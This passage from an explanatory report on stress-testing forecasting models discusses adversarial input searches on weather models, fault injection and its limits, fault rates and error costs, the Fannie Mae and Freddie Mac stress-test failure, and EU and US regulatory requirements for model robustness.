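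The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements. In the experiments, though, the percentage is a noise level, and the search could make tiny changes all over the globe. Each starting state has more than 5 million values, so by the square-root rule for the simple linear model, the worst change would be over 2,000 times as effective as a random one of the same size. GenCast is not linear, but this gives an idea of why such small changes can matter.

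A model can react only slightly to most small changes and still react strongly to a few carefully chosen ones, so these results need not conflict with Selz and Craig's finding that tiny differences grow too slowly in some AI weather models. Imgrund and colleagues didn't run the same search on a physics-based model, so their experiment doesn't show how much more vulnerable GenCast is than conventional forecasting models.

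They also acknowledge obstacles to a real attack. Their search needs the model's parameters, and an outsider limited to one query per 12-hour forecast cycle would need about 500 days to make 1,000 queries. These obstacles don't affect a tester who has a copy of the model. A more important limitation for testing is that the search changed the finished grid of starting weather. In practice, a weather centre builds this grid by combining raw observations with an earlier forecast, a process that might weaken or distort the harmful pattern.

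Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, searched for and found input changes that made FourCastNet's 24-hour temperature forecast resemble a forecast for 120 hours ahead. The model's developers had found that random noise of 0.3 standard deviations hardly changed the average of its forecasts. By a measure of overall size, the changes found by the search were 0.565 times as large as that noise when they covered the whole globe, and 0.105 times when they covered part of South America. The regional change altered the forecast in that region but didn't fully reproduce the target forecast.

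Calling the searched changes "smaller than noise" is misleading because the noise covered all 20 weather variables, while the changes covered only surface temperature. Spreading the reported totals over only the values that changed gives a typical change of about 0.8 standard deviations for the global version and 0.6 for the regional one, or two to two and a half times the noise. If surface temperature has a standard deviation of roughly 20 degrees worldwide, that is 12 to 15 degrees. The experiment shows that the model's forecasts follow large, smooth errors in its starting temperatures, which is less surprising than a failure caused by imperceptible errors would be.

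### How much does a worst case matter?

The formula for a model's overall error, (1 − p)E + pE′, includes p, the share of forecasts that a fault affects. An adversarial search finds a very high E′ but doesn't estimate p. In the linear example with 100 readings, random changes of ±50 MW have about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of raising the forecast by at least half the worst case. An operator who planned for the full 500 MW as if it were an ordinary fault would waste a lot of money on reserves.

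The Swiss experiment shows the same gap between ordinary errors and chosen ones. Chen and colleagues used archived weather forecasts as inputs, which must have contained ordinary errors, and the model was wrong by only 1.58 percent on average, or about 130 MW at 8,000 MW. But a deliberately chosen error of at most 1°F changed some forecasts by more than 500 MW. Weather services often differ by as much as 1°F, but those differences rarely form the most harmful pattern.

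Some worst cases are quite likely, however. If each reading can change by at most 5 degrees, the most harmful change for the linear demand model that uses the past day's average temperature is to raise every reading by 5 degrees, which a miscalibrated thermometer could do. When a search finds a harmful pattern, the tester should ask whether a simple fault could produce something similar.

It also helps to alter the pattern slightly, for instance by shifting it by an hour or halving its size. If the harm disappears, an accidental fault is unlikely to cause it. If the harm remains, the search has probably found a family of dangerous inputs, and the tester can add a new fault operator to the list and estimate how often such faults occur.

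If someone might deliberately tamper with the data, the chance of a random match no longer matters. The probability of a harmful change then depends on who has access, what they know about the model and what they would gain, none of which the experiment measures. A tester can still report how large the changes must be before the forecast moves by more than the operator can handle. In the example with 100 readings, the largest movement is ten times the limit on each reading, so 250 MW of spare generation covers any combination of changes of up to 25 MW per reading.

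### Why a failed search doesn't prove safety

A search that finds no harmful inputs may just have been a poor search. With TimeMoE, for example, gradient search missed the more harmful inputs even though it had more information about the model than query-only search did. Gradient search raised the model's error by about 30 percent on average, while query-only search raised it by 77 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal switching, which sends inputs through different parts of the network, disrupts the gradients.

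On electricity data, query-only search had no measurable effect on UniTS's error, but gradient search raised it by 18 percent. A tester should therefore try several methods and report the worst result. Running the search on a linear model first is a useful check, because the tester can calculate the true worst case for that model and see whether the search finds it.

For some networks, an exact search can find the most harmful input. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) uses mixed-integer linear programming to do this for demand models built from straight-line pieces, and proposes training on the harmful inputs as a remedy. The method divides the possible inputs into groups according to which pieces of the network they use. It discards a group once it can prove that nothing in it is more harmful than the worst input found so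 far. When no groups remain, that input is the worst case. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the method quickly becomes impractical for large models.

Even an exact result holds only for the windows and limits that the tester chose. A search over temperature errors of up to 5 degrees can prove that no such error moves the forecast by more than 300 MW, but it would miss a feed that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and reports 18 degrees as 64.4.

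## How well do the results predict reliability in deployment?

A stress test measures how much a given fault worsens a forecast. To choose a model, an operator also needs to know how often the fault occurs, whether other checks catch it, how people use the forecast and how serious an error would be.

Suppose model A has an average error of 1.0 on clean inputs and 5.0 on faulty ones, while model B has 1.2 and 1.5. By the formula for overall error, (1 − p)E + pE′, the two models are equally good when

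1.0 + 4.0p = 1.2 + 0.3p,

which gives p = 0.2/3.7, or about 5.4 percent. B is therefore the better choice only if more than 5.4 percent of inputs are faulty, even though its error under faults is less than a third of A's.

### How many forecasts does a fault affect?

The share of affected forecasts can be much larger than the share of bad readings. Suppose a meter fails once a month for six hours, which spoils 0.8 percent of its readings. If the model forecasts every hour from the past 168 hours, each failure appears in 173 consecutive windows, or 24 percent of the month's forecasts. Which of two models looks more reliable can depend on whether 0.8 or 24 percent of forecasts are assumed to be affected.

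The right value of p depends on where the tester put the faults. If they were all at the end of the window, the error of 5.0 describes forecasts made during or just after a failure, so p is close to 0.8 percent. If the tester spread them evenly over the window, 5.0 is an average over all positions, so p is 24 percent.

How often a model receives faulty input also depends on how many sensors it uses and whether they fail together. If a model uses 20 sensors and each is faulty 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one is faulty 9.5 percent of the time. If all 20 share a data feed and fail only when it does, the model receives faulty input only 0.5 percent of the time, but then every input is wrong at once. A test that breaks one sensor at a time doesn't measure the harm from a shared failure.

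A benchmark's mix of mild and strong faults may also differ from the mix in service. Windmann and colleagues, for example, draw severities evenly from a standard range that they did not estimate from faults in the field. The following made-up errors show how the mix can reverse a ranking:

| | Mild fault | Medium fault | Strong fault | Average, equal shares | Average, 90% mild, 9% medium, 1% strong |
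|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.70 | 1.25 |
| Model D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A tester who publishes the error at each severity lets operators recalculate the average for their own mix. A single score doesn't.

Many operators don't know their fault rates because nobody has marked the bad readings in their records. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) also used sensor data without such labels. To measure how many faults a detector missed, the researchers injected brief spikes into 1.5 percent of the data and bursts of noise into 6.5 percent. They chose those percentages, so an operator can't use them as estimates of how often sensors fail.

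One remedy is to check a random sample by hand, using maintenance logs and neighbouring sensors. If an engineer examines 200 windows and finds faults in four, the estimated rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5 percent. That estimate is just precise enough to choose model A over model B. Counting an automatic filter's alarms would be quicker, but it would miss faults that look like normal data, as some stuck readings do.

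### What does an error cost?

The 5.4 percent threshold assumes that every unit of error does the same harm. For a grid operator, small errors use up some spare generation, while an error larger than the reserve may force it to cut off customers. Suppose each unit of error does 1 unit of harm up to an error of 2.0, where the reserve runs out, and 10 units after that. If every error equals the model's average for that type of input, a faulty input does 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 units of harm with model A and 1.5 with model B. B is then the better choice once faults affect more than 0.65 percent of forecasts.

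Filters and people push the threshold back up:

| Situation | Model B is better if faults affect more than |
|---|---|
| Every unit of error costs the same | 5.4% |
| The same, but a filter fully repairs four-fifths of the faults | 27% |
| Errors beyond 2.0 cost ten times as much per unit | 0.65% |
| The same, but staff replace three-quarters of A's bad forecasts with a fallback whose error is 2.0 | 2.4% |

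The test results are identical in all four rows, yet the highest threshold is about forty times the lowest.

In the last row, staff help only with model A, whose errors are large enough to notice. Staff may step in less often than expected, because a forecast made from bad data can look normal. An operator can measure the share they catch by mixing some of these forecasts into a training exercise and counting how many staff question.

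### What does a test without failures prove?

Suppose a tester defines a failure as an error above 500 MW, injects faults into 300 independent windows and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5 percent when r is about 1 percent, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

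This limit applies to forecasts made from faulty inputs. If the model forecasts every hour and 2 percent of its inputs are faulty, it makes about 175 such forecasts a year. A failure rate of 1 percent would mean one or two failures a year, which might be acceptable for a warehouse but not for a hospital.

The calculation also requires independent trials. If the 300 windows come from only ten storms, and the model either handles all of a storm or fails throughout it, the test has only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

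Untested kinds of fault create an even bigger gap. Suppose the 300 trials cover the kinds that make up 90 percent of faults in service. The other 10 percent are of a different kind, such as a feed that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the model might fail on all of them. The failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Thousands more trials with the original faults would barely lower this figure, but a few dozen with the missing kind could lower it a lot.

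### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

The best check is to run the frozen model on faults that actually happened. An operator can look for past periods when a meter failed and a second meter, or a later correction, supplies the right values. The model then forecasts from both the faulty and the correct data, as in a test with injected faults. If injected thermometer faults raise the error by 300 MW on average and recorded ones raise it by 320 MW, the injected faults are a good substitute. An increase of 900 MW from the recorded faults would mean that the fault operator omits something important. Windmann and colleagues call for this kind of validation before anyone relies on their benchmark for a particular system.

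Other fields offer some evidence on how well results carry over. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that trace data errors to their cause, compared 258 runs on injected faults with 60 runs on real incidents, using the same three language models. The two sets had no types of fault in common. The real incidents were almost all logic mistakes in a data pipeline that produced no error message, whereas the injected faults included structural damage, some of which caused visible errors. Even so, the models ranked in the same order on both sets.

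The matching order of the three models is only mildly encouraging, because the 60 runs came from ten incidents and three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six. The models also ranged from a small, older one to a much stronger one, so most sensible tests would probably have ranked them the same way. According to the paper, injection is a way to cover more kinds of fault, and the injected mix should not be read as the natural one.

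Computer security has dealt with this problem for longer. Fuzzers are programs that look for bugs in software by feeding it unusual inputs, and researchers often compare them on software with bugs planted in it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) lists several weaknesses of this practice. Some tools can plant bugs only in code that a sample run has already reached, which leaves out rarely used parts. They produce few types of bug, and the planted code can look unnatural, for instance because of obviously machine-made variable names. A developer can then tune a fuzzer to find planted bugs without making it better at finding real ones, so researchers typically report results on real programs as well.

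Injected sensor faults can also be recognizably artificial. A simulated stuck sensor might repeat a value to the last decimal place, while a real one's readings vary slightly. A filter that looks for exact repeats would then catch every simulated fault but miss the real ones.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) reports a much larger comparison, covering 204 image recognition models and 213 test conditions. Some conditions altered the pictures artificially, for example by adding noise, and others used photographs that differed naturally from the training set. Robustness to the artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to the natural ones. Some sensor faults are easy to copy, so this result doesn't discredit every test that injects faults. Adding ten degrees to every reading, for example, almost exactly reproduces the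 error of a miscalibrated thermometer. The result is a stronger warning about invented storms and regime changes, which are much harder to imitate accurately.

Stress-test results may not hold even for another trained copy of the same model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal held-out accuracy can behave differently under stress, even if they differ only in the random seed used for training.

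Two models with the same held-out error can respond differently to the same faulty input. Suppose a demand model uses two thermometers that always agreed in the training data, and demand rises by 50 MW per degree. The model could put the whole coefficient on the first thermometer, put it all on the second, or give each 25 MW per degree. All three versions make identical forecasts as long as the thermometers agree. If the first thermometer reads ten degrees too high, the forecasts rise by 500, 0 and 250 MW respectively. Retraining could move the model from one version to another without changing its held-out error, so an operator who retrains every month should also repeat the stress test every month.

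### When faults and real changes come together

The formula for overall error holds only if faults do about as much harm in service as they did in the test. Winter Storm Uri is a reason to doubt this. Zhao and colleagues describe its sensor outages and record demand as part of the same causal chain, which means that sensors were most likely to fail when good data mattered most.

Injecting faults on random days can underestimate the error they cause in deployment, because real faults may be more common in the conditions where they do more damage. Suppose each degree of cold adds 50 MW of heating demand, and a stuck thermometer is typically wrong by 2 degrees on an ordinary day and 20 degrees on a stormy one. The fault then adds 100 MW to the forecast error on an ordinary day and 1,000 MW on a stormy one. If 10 of every 1,000 days are stormy, a tester who injects the fault on random days will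 find an average effect of 109 MW. But if the thermometer sticks on 1 percent of ordinary days and half of stormy ones, the average effect on the days when it really sticks is 402 MW, almost four times as large. Testers could get closer to that figure by injecting faults into windows from past cold spells and giving those windows more weight.

The blackout in Texas created another difficulty, because it left millions of people without power for days. Their meters correctly recorded that they used no electricity, but they still wanted heating. A model that receives these readings in its input window may forecast too little demand for the days after the power returns, and a tester who treats them as actual demand will penalise forecasts that correctly anticipated how much power people needed. Anyone replaying the storm should leave out the blackout hours or replace the readings with estimates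 of what demand would have been without the blackout.

The COVID-19 lockdowns, by contrast, were purely a real change. Take two simple forecasts for an hour when demand is normally 4,000 MW. Forecast X repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier, and forecast Y averages the values from the past four weeks. The table shows their errors after a meter reads 600 MW too low for one week, and after a lockdown permanently lowers demand by 600 MW:

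| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X after the meter fault | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y after the meter fault | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| X in the lockdown | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y in the lockdown | 600 | 450 | 300 | 150 | 0 |

A stress test that scores only the first week after the fault would favour Y, which is slower to adjust to the lockdown. A filter that rejects unusually low readings would make both forecasts worse, because it would keep replacing correct values with outdated ones.

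An operator can test how a model handles a change like the 2020 lockdowns by training it on data up to early 2020 and then running it on the lockdown records. This backtest covers only one event, and a pretrained foundation model may already have been trained on data from that period.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed an official stress test for six years before they failed. Each quarter, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), calculated whether their capital would last through ten years of bad conditions. This was a scenario test, with no corrupted data, but it resembled anomaly injection in that OFHEO ran a frozen model on chosen inputs and others treated a good result as proof of safety. In 2002, three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting the standard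 was "effectively zero".

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury. To find out what went wrong, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). That part covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

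The main problem was that the model was out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lending practices changed. When Frame and colleagues ran the old model with actual house prices and interest rates, it still predicted that around 0.5 percent of loans would default within two years for both 2007 and 2008. The true figures were about 2.0 and 2.5 percent. Since the inputs were accurate, the error came from how the model turned them into a forecast.

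Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut its forecast errors by about half after 2006. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

The scenario was also too mild. Its house prices fell 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with 18 percent in the real crisis, and they rose for the first ten quarters, when the default risk of new mortgages is increasing. The test covered only loans already on the books, even though loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the losses.

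Frame and colleagues estimate that a regularly updated model with extra information, such as borrowers' credit scores, would have revealed the shortage of capital a year earlier. They estimate that it would have done so at the end of 2006 if its scenario had been the actual path of house prices, but no regulator knew in 2006 what prices would do. They also don't consider a test flawed merely because the eventual crisis was worse than its scenario, since holding enough capital to survive any conceivable crisis could cost more than it is worth.

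Fannie Mae's data were also faulty, and in 2005 OFHEO made the company correct irregularities in its accounts. The corrected figures put its capital below a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. They also showed that in 2003 its capital was almost exactly at the level required by the stress test, which it had appeared to pass comfortably.

OFHEO never updated the model, possibly because the law required it to publish everything, down to the individual parameters, which made any change a burden. Publishing a test in full is still a good idea, because others can then check it. But whoever runs the test should also set dates for revising it.

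Bidder, Giacomini and McKenna (2016), in *Stress Testing with Misspecified Models*, offer a way to look for an outdated relationship before it does harm. They keep the regulator's scenario fixed and search for the most damaging way its forecasting model could be wrong, within limits set by the regulator's judgement. They demonstrate this on a model the New York Fed uses to project how economic conditions affect US banks.

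A similar check on the demand model would change the coefficient of 50 MW per degree and leave the temperatures as they are. If more homes install air conditioning and the true coefficient rises to 65, a heat wave 10 degrees above normal adds 650 MW to demand, but the model predicts 500. Testing with faulty thermometer readings would not reveal this 150 MW gap.

### What do laws and regulators require?

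Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must withstand "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness requirement as covering accidents and the cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate acts. On that reading, a test with broken sensors provides evidence of robustness, and an adversarial search provides evidence of cybersecurity.

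Nolte and colleagues note that the robustness duty applies to a whole AI system, while most technical research deals with the model alone. This is a good reason to inject faults into the raw feed with the usual filters running. The article that sets this duty requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and consistent performance, but it doesn't define "consistent", list any faults or set a pass mark.

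The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which are late. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness on its project page for *AI trustworthiness framework*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions the delayed standards as one reason companies were finding compliance harder than expected. The rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

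Many demand-forecasting models will probably never have to meet Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an AI system for electricity supply or other critical infrastructure is high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component". The July amendment narrowed that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes systems that only improve efficiency.

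In draft guidelines, the European Commission places a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid outside the high-risk group, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, while accepting that its errors could affect grid stability. But it counts a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component. The legal duty therefore depends more on a forecast's purpose than on how much harm an error could cause.

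US bank regulators have moved towards looser requirements. The older guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was fairly specific about inputs. The version adopted by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, called for banks to test models over a range of input values, including extreme ones, to find the limits within which they work, and cautioned that a single test is rarely enough.

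The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 text. It states that testing "may include" an assessment of data quality and inputs, but does not mention extreme values. It puts more emphasis on comparing a model's output with later outcomes and monitoring for deterioration. Either practice could have exposed OFHEO's outdated default model.

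The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI without defining the term, so it is unclear whether it covers a pretrained forecasting model that generates many possible futures.
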